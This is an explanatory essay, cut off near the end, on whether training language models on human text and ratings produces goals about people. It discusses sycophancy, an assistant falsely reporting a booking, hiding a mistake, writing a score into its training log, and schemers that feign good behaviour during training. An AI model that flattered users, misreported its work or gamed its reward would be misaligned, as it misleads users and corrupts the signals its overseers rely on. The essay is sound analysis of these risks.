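# Would AI trained on human text and human approval acquire goals about humans?

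## What training on human feedback rewards, and what a human-directed goal is

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text piece by piece. Developers train these networks largely on text that people wrote, and then on people's judgements of the networks' replies. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this training produces only skills and habits or also goals. If it does produce goals, some could be about people, because the training signal comes from people. Such goals might include winning people's approval or having people around whose behaviour is easy to predict.

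In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI suspected that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Trials before the launch had looked fine because the users in them liked the model.

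Training pushed a system towards thumbs-ups, and the system then behaved in ways that collect them. Whether it wanted them depends on what exactly the training adjusts and on what "want" would have to mean for a neural network.

### Predicting what people write

Training starts with prediction. The model reads a stretch of text and, at every position, gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter, use the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Their model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The real text continues with "all". The loss at this position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real continuation, so −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. Had the text gone on with "that", the loss would have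 been 2.53. Over a text of T tokens the quantity to minimise is the average:

loss = (1/T) × Σ −log p(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

If the model gives the correct token at the next position a probability of 0.90, the loss there is 0.11 and the average loss over the two positions is about 0.46. The training algorithm then slightly changes the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, to lower that average. If the change raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.60, the loss at that position falls from 0.82 to 0.51.

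The text already exists when the model guesses the next token. After a wrong guess, the algorithm feeds in the correct token and continues, so guesses don't affect the text that follows. The loss also has no term for whether a text is true, kind or worth reading, so a token from a crank's pamphlet counts as much as one from a chemistry textbook.

Developers then train the model with the same loss on a smaller set of instructions paired with good responses, which turns a system that continues text into one that answers questions.

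### Predicting what people prefer

For approval, the standard method shows a person two replies to the same prompt and records which one the person prefers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual model of such choices, the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each reply a score r and assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 0.5 chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 0.73, and a lead of three raises it to 0.95. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the probabilities. Because the scale has no fixed zero, it is slightly imprecise to speak of an "amount" of approval.

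Nobody observes the scores directly, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to produce them. It is typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Developers train it to predict which reply people chose, much as they trained the language model to predict people's words. Its loss for each recorded choice is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.31 if it scores the preferred reply one point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower.

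The reinforcement step uses the reward model as the grader. The assistant writes replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the weights in proportion to

(score − baseline) × gradient of log p(reply, given the prompt)

Suppose four replies score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the baseline for each is the average score of the other three. The best reply beats its baseline by 1.33, so the update makes it more likely. The reply at 1.0 equals its baseline, so the update doesn't push it either way. The two at 0.5 fall short by 0.67 and become less likely. The reward model is only a proxy for what people prefer, and Lambert notes that too much optimisation against it can produce repeated phrases and nonsense. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant's output probabilities drift from those it started with.

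In this standard set-up one prompt and one reply make up a complete episode. A reply earns nothing for what it does to the user next week. (Developers can also train on whole conversations, and then an early message can earn credit for a later rating.)

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a slightly different kind of data, because a user rates one reply without comparing it to another. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, therefore used an algorithm that learns from unpaired good and bad examples. They had the current model talk to simulated users, trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the cycle.

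### Approval is one signal among several

Assistants are trained on more than human ratings, and this is truer in 2026 than it was in 2022. In the September 2026 version of the book, Lambert describes three kinds of training that follow the initial prediction stage: imitation of good answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about a million instruction examples, about a million preference pairs and about ten thousand checkable prompts. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 relied much more on checkable problems, and its developers used preference reward models in the final stage. Several newer recipes train a separate specialist model for each domain and then train one final model to match them.

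The preferences need not come from people either. In Constitutional AI, people write principles and an AI system rates behaviour against them (Van Roy, 2025, *Reward Learning*, lecture notes). OpenAI says the factors it considers when setting reward signals for ChatGPT include correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with its written rules, as well as whether users like the answers.

A system that spent most of its reinforcement learning on passing automatic tests has had less opportunity to learn about pleasing people. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much less, because the leading companies do not publish the full details of their training.

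### From a reply to a changed weight

In training on human feedback, an assistant's output affects the reader's state of mind, the reader expresses approval, the system records a score, and the training process uses that score to update the assistant's weights. A case from Williams and colleagues helps distinguish these steps. A user asks for a table at a rooftop restaurant for an anniversary. The booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see, and the trained assistant tells the user that it has booked the table.

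Suppose an AI assistant tells a user that it has booked a restaurant table when it hasn't. The user believes it, is pleased, and gives a thumbs-up. The system stores a positive label, and the next update makes similar claims more likely. The update doesn't depend on whether the reservation exists.

The "user" was another language model, which the researchers had set up to produce plausible ratings, so the training did not depend on a pleased user either. On the ordinary view, nobody's state of mind was involved, yet the weights still changed. Training with any reward model is similar. People compared some replies, perhaps months ago, and the reward model now scores new replies that no person has read.

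### What counts as a goal

A goal is an outcome that a system represents and selects its actions to bring about, even in situations unlike its training. This last condition separates a goal from a rule that produces the same outcome only in familiar situations. Lambert introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. The thermostat may learn the rule "heater on below 70, otherwise off". If the switch is then wired backwards, the rule still sends "on" in a cold room, so the heater stays off and the room stays cold. A system with the goal of a 70-degree room would work out what had happened and send the opposite signal. Nobody could have told the two systems apart under the original wiring.

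The same difficulty arises at every link of the chain, because in ordinary training the links occur together. A real reservation pleases the user, who presses the button, which produces the label. A single training record is therefore consistent with a goal about any of these links, or about the quality the person was trying to judge.

| Where the goal attaches | In the booking case | What the system would pursue |
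|---|---|---|
| The quality judged | No table exists | A real reservation, or failing that an honest report |
| The output | A cheerful confirmation | Text of that kind, whoever reads it |
| The person's state of mind | The user believes the evening is arranged | Satisfied users, whether or not they are right to be |
| Expressed approval | A thumbs-up | Presses of the button |
| The recorded score | A positive label | The label, with or without a press |
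| The weight update | Confirmations become more likely | Particular changes to its own weights, or none |

It also matters whether a system pursues one of these things as a final goal, which is an end in itself, or as an instrumental goal, which is a means to another end. In Van Roy's example, a chess player protects the queen only because doing so helps to win. He uses a small model to show how badly things can go when a means is treated as an end. An agent can reach a valuable destination only through a waypoint, where it loses one point per step, and each trip takes a very long time. Suppose the reward function gives the agent a twentieth of the destination's value for standing at the waypoint. If trips are long enough, the policy that maximises this reward stays at the waypoint forever and loses a point per step by the true measure.

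Something like this happened in a 2017 experiment that Van Roy recounts. People compared short clips of play from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. The trained agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped. People had presumably preferred clips that showed progress towards the key, and the learned reward function scored that progress as if it were the goal.

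Approval is that sort of waypoint. Developers collect it because it tends to accompany good help, but when the reward is built from approval, approval raises the reward whether or not the help is good. The analogy is limited because Van Roy's result concerns policies that maximise a given reward function, and a network that scores well under a reward function need not represent the reward, or anything else, as a goal.

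A human-directed goal is a final goal whose object is people or something people produce, such as their approval, their text or their welfare. Users' satisfaction and their button presses both count as such objects. A system whose final goal is to prove theorems, and which flatters its raters so that they will keep it running, has no human-directed goal, since it would stop flattering them once that no longer helped it prove theorems. People help to produce the recorded score, but a system that aims at the number itself doesn't need them once it can get the number written some other way, so it makes more sense to treat that as a different kind of goal. A human-directed goal also need not be a kind one, since a system could have people's approval as its only final goal and still treat them terribly.

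### Acting, aiming, and aiming with more power

Discussions of approval-seeking AI tend to run together three claims that need different evidence:

- The system acts as if it sought approval.
- It represents approval and selects its actions to bring approval about.
- It would still aim at approval if it had far more power than it has now.

The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that a system can act this way. OpenAI observed a pattern of replies and described it by saying that the model "aimed to please the user". A large set of agreeable habits, such as praising the user's plan, sharing their outrage and reporting success, would produce the same pattern. The false bookings in Williams and colleagues' study could also reflect either an aim to please or a set of habits.

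Researchers could test whether a system aims at approval by putting it in situations where its habits would lose approval. If a user says that flattery irritates him and marks it down, a system that aims at his approval would become blunt, while one that flatters out of habit would continue. Bluntness wouldn't prove that the system aims at approval, because a model trained on a great deal of dialogue might become blunt simply because bluntness usually follows such a remark. Better evidence would be something inside the network that tracks expected approval across very different situations and changes the system's choices when researchers alter it.

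A system could also seek approval without being sycophantic. If its raters are careful and well informed, the easiest way to please them is to do the job properly, so under good supervision we would expect good behaviour from both an approval-seeking system and a helpful one.

An assistant that can only write replies has to gain approval by writing ones that people like. If it controlled the feedback records, or the people who give the feedback, other methods might become easier. It is also uncertain whether a goal that exists today would survive the further training that produces a system that powerful, and whether the system would still count the same things as approval. A direct test would have to give the system the control that makes the question worrying, or falsely convince it that it had that control.

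## How training selects among goals that fit the same feedback

Reinforcement learning trains an assistant by repeating one loop many thousands of times. The network writes a reply, a grader scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the reply more likely if it scored above its baseline and less likely if it scored below. The weights with the most influence on the reply change most, so making a reply more likely tends to strengthen the computation that produced it, though it can also strengthen another computation that leads to the same words. Alex Turner originally wrote in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it, but later corrected the essay because this isn't true in general.

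The score depends only on the reply, not on the reason for it. Two networks that give the same replies to every training prompt therefore earn the same scores, however different they are inside. If training produces one rather than the other, something besides the scores must explain it, such as the starting weights or how easily small steps lead to each network.

### Three assistants and a thousand conversations

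Three hypothetical assistants have different goals. One wants to help users, one wants users to thank it, and one wants the highest score in the training log. In each of 1,000 training conversations, they can do the task well or badly, and the raters are careful. After release, each assistant discovers that a tax calculation it did last month was wrong, and the user hasn't noticed. Each can also write to the training log because someone was careless.

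| When | What the assistant does | Problem solved | Thanks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Does the task properly | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Training | Does the task badly | No | No | 2 |
| After release | Admits the old mistake and fixes it | Yes | No | 3 |
| After release | Says nothing about the mistake | No | Yes | 8 |
| After release | Ends the chat and writes a 10 into the log | No | No | 10 |

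In training, all three assistants do the task properly 1,000 times. Each transcript is equally likely under all three motives, so an observer who started with equal odds on them would still have equal odds after reading every transcript. After release, the first assistant admits the mistake, the second keeps quiet, and the third edits the log.

Now suppose that 20 of the training conversations had contained an old mistake, and that the raters knew about it and gave 9 for admitting it and 2 for silence. The assistant that wants thanks would stay silent and lose seven points in each of the 20, and the updates would weaken whatever made it keep quiet. (If the raters had missed the mistake and rewarded silence, the updates would have weakened the wish to help.) The assistant that wants a high score would admit the mistake every time, because admitting it scored higher. So varied training can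 remove a motive that sometimes leads to low-scoring behavior, but a reward-seeker, a system that aims at the score itself, does well on any scored test if it correctly guesses what the grader likes.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this kind of ambiguity in the video game CoinRun, where a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin, the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't rely on memorising them. During training the coin always lay at the far right. The researchers then tested the agents, without further training, on levels where the coin lay somewhere else. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of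 goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something that only coincided with the intended goal in training.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often. Shah and colleagues (2022) replicated the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found a similar fix. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

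Success rates can hide the failure. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the right end of the level didn't seek out the coin when its position was random, and kept moving right, past it. The agent still got the coin in 59.13% of those levels, which could be mistaken for a moderate interest in coins. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's better avoidance of monsters and lava could plausibly explain the gap.

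The original agent's network had two parts, one that estimated future reward and one that chose the moves. The first part gave high estimates near the end wall whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An agent that followed the estimates would have stayed at the wall, but this agent ran through and kept going right all 114 times it reached it. A single training run had produced a different substitute for the coin in each part, the end wall in the first and moving right in the second.

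Another of their games is closer to the case of approval, because the substitute goal was a means to the rewarded one. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

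These agents may not have had goals, only rules like the thermostat's. An agent that runs through a wall and keeps going might just follow the rule "go right, and jump over whatever is in the way". Langosco and colleagues use a looser, behavioural test, based on whether an agent pursuing some reward would be more likely to produce the observed path than an arbitrary policy would. The experiment is therefore good evidence that feedback can fail to determine which of several correlated things an agent's behaviour will track, but much weaker evidence about goals inside a network. It is also several years old, and its small networks learned from pixels and had nothing like a language model's knowledge of people.

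### What kinds of motive would pass

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith classifies the systems that could come out of training with good scores. He assumes these systems have goals and make plans, and asks what their goals could be.

- A training saint pursues the specified goal, roughly whatever earns reward across all the situations one could construct while leaving the reward process as it is.
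- A misgeneralised non-training-gamer pursues something else that went along with the specified goal, as the CoinRun agent did.
- A reward-on-the-episode seeker understands that it is in training and values some part of the reward process for its own sake. Its concern stops at the end of the episode, the stretch of time over which training actively pressures it to do well.
- A schemer also understands that it is in training and also aims at reward, but only as a means to power for itself or other AIs later.

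Carlsmith compares the last two to engineers. One simply loves good performance reviews, while the other wants them to get a raise and buy a nicer house. A schemer is like the second engineer, but wants power instead of a raise. In a toy example he takes from Hubinger and colleagues, a robot wants to go to location B, but its trainers reward it for going to A. It goes to A throughout training so that the updates don't change its goal, then heads for B once the updates stop.

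The assistant that wants thanks is hard to place in this scheme. If careful raters reward good help, thanks is a by-product and the assistant has misgeneralised. If the reward is the user's thumbs-up itself, thumbs-ups earn reward in every situation, so an assistant that wants them qualifies as a training saint, though the term doesn't mean that the system is good for people. The assistant could equally count as a system that values part of the reward process. Carlsmith concedes that the line between the reward process and the thing it rewards "can get blurry fast", and it is blurry from the start when approval is the training signal.

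A goal's time horizon also matters. An assistant that wants approval for its current reply has no reason to look beyond that reply. One that wants as much approval as possible over the coming century might behave well now to have more influence over people later. It would then meet Carlsmith's definition of a schemer, even though its goal is about people.

Carlsmith estimates a roughly 25% chance that a somewhat better-than-human system would scheme if it had coherent goals, understood its situation, and was trained by the standard methods on long real-world tasks. He says this number is a gut judgment.

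### Whether reward becomes what the system wants

Turner argues that reinforcement learning won't usually produce a reward optimiser, which he defines as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

Turner argues that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. When someone out for pizza with friends takes a bite, the taste releases reward in the brain, and learning strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". Most people weren't thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", so learning doesn't strengthen that thought. Turner then imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the AI's habits of recognising rubbish, picking it up and binning it. Later the AI works out what the button does. If it seized the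 button, the reward would train it to press buttons and leave rubbish on the floor, so an AI that cares about binning rubbish has a reason not to seize it.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward does not especially favor systems that pursue reward. In his example, an agent gets reward only when it reaches a target, and the target is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the target and for reaching red things, which is the same ambiguity as in the three assistants. Turner also discusses theorems that guarantee some algorithms will find the policy with the highest reward, but only if the learner explores everything. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He points out that if the theorems' conclusion held for people, a person's brain would force them to cross the world for cocaine if the drug were rewarding enough.

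Turner limits the claim to policy-gradient methods that work without a model of the environment, a family that includes the standard update for assistants. He also says he had not yet analysed what happens when the learner is a pretrained language model. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the essay, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The objection is most plausible for agents that plan by predicting the reward of each option and picking the highest.

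A rubbish-collecting robot starts with no thoughts about reward, whereas a language model has read about exams, performance reviews and reinforcement learning itself. In some attempts, it might reason about what the grader will be looking for. If those attempts score better, training makes such reasoning more common. Turner describes the same process in a person who thinks about how rewarding a pizza will be and so gradually comes to care about reward. His argument shows that wanting reward isn't automatic, but whether it is unlikely in a language model depends on how often such thoughts occur and how much they improve its score. Carlsmith agrees that the structure of training doesn't settle whether a model will want reward, but he takes goals close to reward more seriously, because they produce high-scoring behaviour and because developers can expose and penalise a goal such as curiosity,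 which easily leads to behaviour that doesn't earn reward.

### Motives as competitors

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed another approach to the question, the behavioural selection model, which Mallen restates in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. The unit of selection is a cognitive pattern, meaning any recurring piece of computation that drives what the system does. One traces how a pattern's actions affect the grader's score, and how that score affects the pattern's influence in the released system. Then one asks which patterns do most, through their actions during training, to cause their own survival.

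Three families of motives do well. Fitness-seekers aim at that influence itself or at something just before it in the chain, such as reward. Schemers want the influence for what they can do with it later. Kludges are bundles of more specific motives that together earn high scores on the training tasks, such as a desire to flatter users and a habit of writing expected test answers directly into code. All three behave alike in training and exploit a faulty grader when they can.

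On this picture, thanks come some way before the score in the chain, so a wish for thanks raises the score only where the two go together, which is only part of an assistant's training. Nobody thanks the system for solving a mathematics problem that a program checks. A system that wanted only thanks would have no reason to try hard on those problems, and training would favor a system that had one. So if a wish for approval survives mixed training, it seems likelier to survive as one motive among several than as the system's only aim.

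Mallen expects the difference to show after release, when a bundle that training has tuned to familiar tasks would be poor at inventing unprecedented strategies, whereas a competent reward-seeker with more power would look for new ways to get reward. He also thinks the model makes a serious omission by leaving out what happens when a system reflects on its own motives, which he says might be the main cause of the motives the system ends up with.

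Turner and Mallen disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Turner reasons from the thoughts a network already has, while Mallen reasons from the thoughts that would score best if the network had them. How far training moves a network from its existing thoughts toward the best-scoring ones should depend on how long training runs, how varied the tasks are and what the network starts with.

### Starting point, variety, simplicity and order

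*Physics of RL*, an online essay, gives a toy model of that dependence. Suppose a network reasons about reward on a share p of its attempts at a task. Those attempts earn R on average, and the others, which rely on skills local to the task, earn L. Then

expected reward = p × R + (1 − p) × L

If p and L each follow a sigmoid curve and are equally easy to learn, taking the gradient gives the initial push on each:

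push on reward-seeking = p(1 − p)(R − L)

push on local skill = (1 − p) × L(1 − L)

If p = 0.01, R = 0.8 and L = 0.5, the push on reward-seeking is about 0.003 and the push on local skill is about 0.25, so local skill starts out growing more than 80 times as fast. As L approaches R, the advantage of reward-seeking disappears. So on a single task, a rare habit of thinking about reward may never spread, even though it helps at first.

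Now suppose a model is trained on 100 different tasks, and a habit of thinking about reward carries over completely from each task to the others while local skills don't carry over at all. The pushes on reward-seeking add up to about 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 on each local skill. If the habit had started at one attempt in a thousand, it would take more than 800 tasks for the total push on it to exceed the push on each local skill. In the essay's simulations, too, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more task variety it needs to win out.

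Nobody has checked these equations against real training runs, and the essay calls several of the assumptions unrealistic. The equations also give the same advantage to any motive that works across many tasks, including "find out what this person needs and do it". A grader whose scores depart from what people need would favour reward-seeking in particular, because R would be higher for a system that studies the grader. The essay does offer some evidence that the process can happen, citing a real language-model run in which reasoning about reward emerged without anyone intending it.

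Pretraining largely determines how likely each goal is before feedback begins. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns from text to simulate many characters, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, feedback selects among human-like motives the model has already learned. Text contains plenty of people who help because they care, people who help because they love gratitude, and people who study for the exam and forget the subject. All of them would pass the 1,000 conversations, but the most common or most fitting character starts out more likely. This is the main thing that work on language models adds to the coin experiment, whose agents had no human-like motives to start from. It makes familiar human motives more likely, including vanity and people-pleasing.

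Simplicity is another possible tie-breaker, but people use it to argue for opposing conclusions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), also by Mallen, points out that reward-seeking and scheming each involve one goal for all contexts, which gives either an advantage over a bundle of separate goals. A schemer also has to keep checking whether good behaviour still serves its long-term plan. If it never uses that extra reasoning in training, the reasoning may disappear, leaving a plain fitness-seeker.

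Carlsmith estimates the size of these effects. A capable model needs concepts such as honesty and reward whatever its goals are, so a goal requires only the extra machinery that points to a concept the model already has. With 2^50 concepts, a pointer needs about 50 bits. At one bit per parameter, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. If a schemer spends ten steps out of 10,000 deciding to play along, that uses a thousandth of its thinking on each input. He concludes that the extra thinking probably matters more than the simpler goal. The arithmetic is rough, as he says, but it makes it hard to believe that training would favor "wants approval" over "wants to help" because it takes fewer bits to specify.

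A related argument is that many more goals would motivate scheming than honest work, so training might be more likely to produce one of them. Carlsmith replies that even if there were 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, 100 updates that each eliminated half of the remaining scheming goals would cancel that advantage. This works only if something distinguishes schemers during training. If they behave exactly as non-schemers do, training would have to select against the extra thinking that scheming requires, or against some similar side effect.

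The order in which a system learns things could matter as much as any of this. Before a system understands that it is in training, training penalises a goal that lowers its score. Once it understands, the same goal can survive because the system has a reason to hide it. Carlsmith therefore suggests searching for bad goals early, and warns that a goal that forms early enough might lock in even if training would otherwise favour another. Turner expects an agent to settle on a goal that accompanied reward before it could adopt reward itself as a goal. That is plausible for a network that learns about its task long before it learns about reward, but a language model reads about reward and grading before anyone gives it a score.

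The order of training stages also makes it unclear whether a wish for approval would last. In the recipe Lambert describes, preference training comes before reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A wish for approval that formed during preference training would then go through a long period in which nobody approves or disapproves of the system's answers. It might fade from disuse or remain unchanged until the system talks to people again.

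### Evolution and ice cream

Writers on AI risk were arguing about this with an example from biology long before anyone trained a chatbot. Natural selection favoured our ancestors roughly according to how many copies of their genes they left behind, but it produced people who want food, love and friendship and mostly don't care about their gene count. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic of these writers, often uses the example of ice cream. Our ancestors did well by wanting honey and cooked gazelle, but their descendants prefer ice cream, which combines sugar, salt and fat more intensely than anything those ancestors could find. He concludes that optimising hard for one target can produce a mind that wants something else, and that gradient descent gives developers no dependable way to choose what an AI will want.

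Quintin Pope, a more optimistic alignment researcher, replied in 2023 that this compares the wrong things. Evolution changes the genome, which sets up how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. It doesn't write values into a brain, and each generation has to learn nearly everything again. The counterpart of the genome in AI is the training code, and the counterpart of a person's learned connections is the weights. A modern child who learns to love ice cream is therefore a fresh learner in a new environment. The child eats ice cream, the reward circuits fire, and the child wants more. Pope sees nothing surprising in that, and takes the lesson to be that developers shouldn't reward an AI for bad actions. (He grants that this isn't easy, because developers often don't know exactly what a learned reward function rewards.)

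He adds that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them want it. An AI in training will have a concept of human values, and gradient descent acts directly on the network that contains that concept.

Pope is right that the ice cream example tells us little about how one trained system will behave when its surroundings change, because the example compares two separate learners. His point also weakens Turner's use of evolution, but less, because Turner needs only one counterexample to the rule that selecting for something produces a mind that pursues it.

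The best answer to Pope is the CoinRun experiment, which doesn't involve evolution. The agent was a single network, and gradient descent acted directly on its weights. Those weights stayed fixed while the researchers moved the coin, yet the agent ran past it. The researchers also followed Pope's rule about reward, because they rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, never for reaching the wall without it. So goal misgeneralisation can occur within one learner and with a correct reward.

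This problem may be less serious for language models. The CoinRun agent had no prior concept of a coin, while a language model has detailed concepts of help, honesty and flattery, and Pope expects goals that people often demonstrate in text to be much easier to instil. The fix in CoinRun was also small, requiring changes to only 2% of the levels. But it worked because Langosco's team knew that the coin and the wall had always appeared together. For an assistant, someone would have to notice before release that thanks and good help had always appeared together, write conversations that separate them, and find raters who grade those conversations correctly.

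## How likely goals about humans are before any evidence from trained systems

Very few of the goals a mind could have are about people. A mind could want to fill a moon with helium tanks, compute digits of π or keep one lake at exactly four degrees. So anyone who predicts that an AI will want human approval needs a reason to expect that goal rather than one of the many others.

Writers on AI risk more often use this reasoning to argue that goals *good* for people are rare. Grace (2022) sets out that argument before criticising it in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Most goals give a system a reason to control resources, which can bring agents into conflict even when their aims look compatible. Suppose one agent wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if energy is short, each has a reason to keep it from the other.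 A goal about people, such as a wish for approval, is not necessarily good for them.

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, criticises this kind of reasoning. One reader defended the reasoning by imagining an ideal agent whose goal is a random string of bits, with shorter strings more likely. The reader would bet at 999,999 to 1 that this agent won't want to build anime cat-girls. A bet that it won't want thumbs-ups from users looks just as safe, because the string would have to specify what a user and a rating are.

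### Nobody fills the slot at random

By the time developers train a network on people's ratings, it has already learned concepts of people and approval from text, so it isn't filled with random bits.

Changing the assumption about what a network already knows can change the estimate by almost 300 orders of magnitude, as some invented numbers show. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe "human approval" from scratch. A random string then has about one chance in 10^301 of starting with that description. If the network already has 2^50 concepts, it needs about 50 bits to point to one of them, as in Carlsmith's estimate, which raises the chance to about one in 10^15. If it also has shorter labels for concepts it uses more often, a concept that accounts for one use in a thousand needs only about ten bits, and the chance is about one in a thousand. None of these is the probability that a real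 network acquires approval as a goal, since training doesn't pick labels at random.

Quintin Pope went further in his 2023 reply to Yudkowsky, arguing that the minds anyone could build soon lie close together and fairly close to ours. Yudkowsky had pictured the space of minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny part of it. Pope objected that real data with many dimensions almost never fill a sphere. They cluster on thin, tangled strands with vast gaps between them, so the size of the whole space is a poor guide to the distance between two things that actually occur. He expects minds to cluster because few learning processes work well, and the one that works for language resembles the brain's, since both use a lot of prediction and a little reinforcement learning to steer it. There are also few datasets large enough to train on, and most of them consist of human text.

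Pope infers from two machine learning results that networks trained in similar ways differ little internally. Researchers have joined parts of networks from separate training runs and found that the combined network works. Others have trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers.

These results are good evidence that networks with similar training resemble one another, but much weaker evidence that the networks resemble people. They provide very little evidence about goals, because two minds can share a concept of gratitude even if only one of them wants to receive it.

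Pope's view, mentioned earlier, is more relevant to goals: tendencies people often demonstrate in text are easier to instil. Yudkowsky uses copying a strawberry down to the level of its cells as an example of a task that would be hard to give an AI safely. Pope answers that text contains almost no examples of people doing this, but a great many examples of people acting on human values. Text also contains a great many examples of people fishing for compliments. If Pope is right about data, a wish for approval should be one of the easier goals to instil, including by accident.

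Grace gives a reason to expect learned values to be close to the originals too. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. If a set of values lacked a single component, such as boredom, the best possible future by those values might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet networks that learn faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. People make that kind of omission when they draw a face, or write down their values, from memory.

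I think comparing training on ratings to learning faces from photographs makes ratings look too reliable. A network trained on photographs learns from actual faces, but one trained on ratings learns from what raters thought of some replies, so it also learns any mistake the raters make consistently. Grace also makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and fakes the right values, because its real values could be almost anything.

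### Human concepts in a tangle

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is probably the best-known case for pessimism about AI. The book's website has a page whose title begins *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier*. Their short answer is "Yes, but this doesn't help much."

They compare the problem to monkeys at typewriters. A million monkeys won't produce the collected works of Shakespeare. If you settle for the first act of *Hamlet*, and correct each typo to the nearest real word, their chances improve astronomically and are still hopeless. (If the chance starts at one in 10^1000 and improves by a factor of 10^900, it is still only one in 10^100.)

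Yudkowsky and Soares think complicated machinery drives an AI's behaviour, and that the goals of a much smarter system would depend on where many internal forces settle. They don't expect an AI to learn human words and then steer towards what people mean by their favourite ones. Human concepts that have short names in the system's vocabulary might become part of this machinery, and some drives loosely related to them might survive. Yudkowsky has guessed that one such drive could be a wish for pseudo-humans who are easy to predict.

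The analogy of monkeys typing *Hamlet* supports the claim that good goals are improbable, but not the claim that goals about people are. If someone corrected every typo to the nearest real word, the monkeys still wouldn't write *Hamlet*, but everything they wrote would be in English words. Similarly, an AI could be very unlikely to care about people as we would wish, yet quite likely to have some drive that involves them. Yudkowsky and Soares mention chatbots that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic users psychotic, which is a goal about people if it is a goal at all.

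### What a count can show

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this style of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They respond to the argument that training will probably produce a schemer because so many goals would motivate scheming, and they do so by giving a parallel argument whose conclusion is known to be false.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add numbers below 10,000 using 992 pairs of numbers, and it learned to solve new problems. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every pair. Almost every assignment that gets the 992 training pairs right gets most of the others wrong, so if training had chosen among those assignments at random, the network would have been useless on new problems.

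Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some of the bad networks by rewarding a network for failing on examples outside its training set. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training passed close to them but ended at a network that scored 98.5% on new examples.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Under this rule, the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, a nineteenth-century puzzle. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is drawn at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

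- Pick the chord's two ends at random on the circle, and the answer is 1/3, because the second end has to land in the third of the circle farthest from the first.
- Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, and the answer is 1/2, because the point has to lie in the half nearer the centre.
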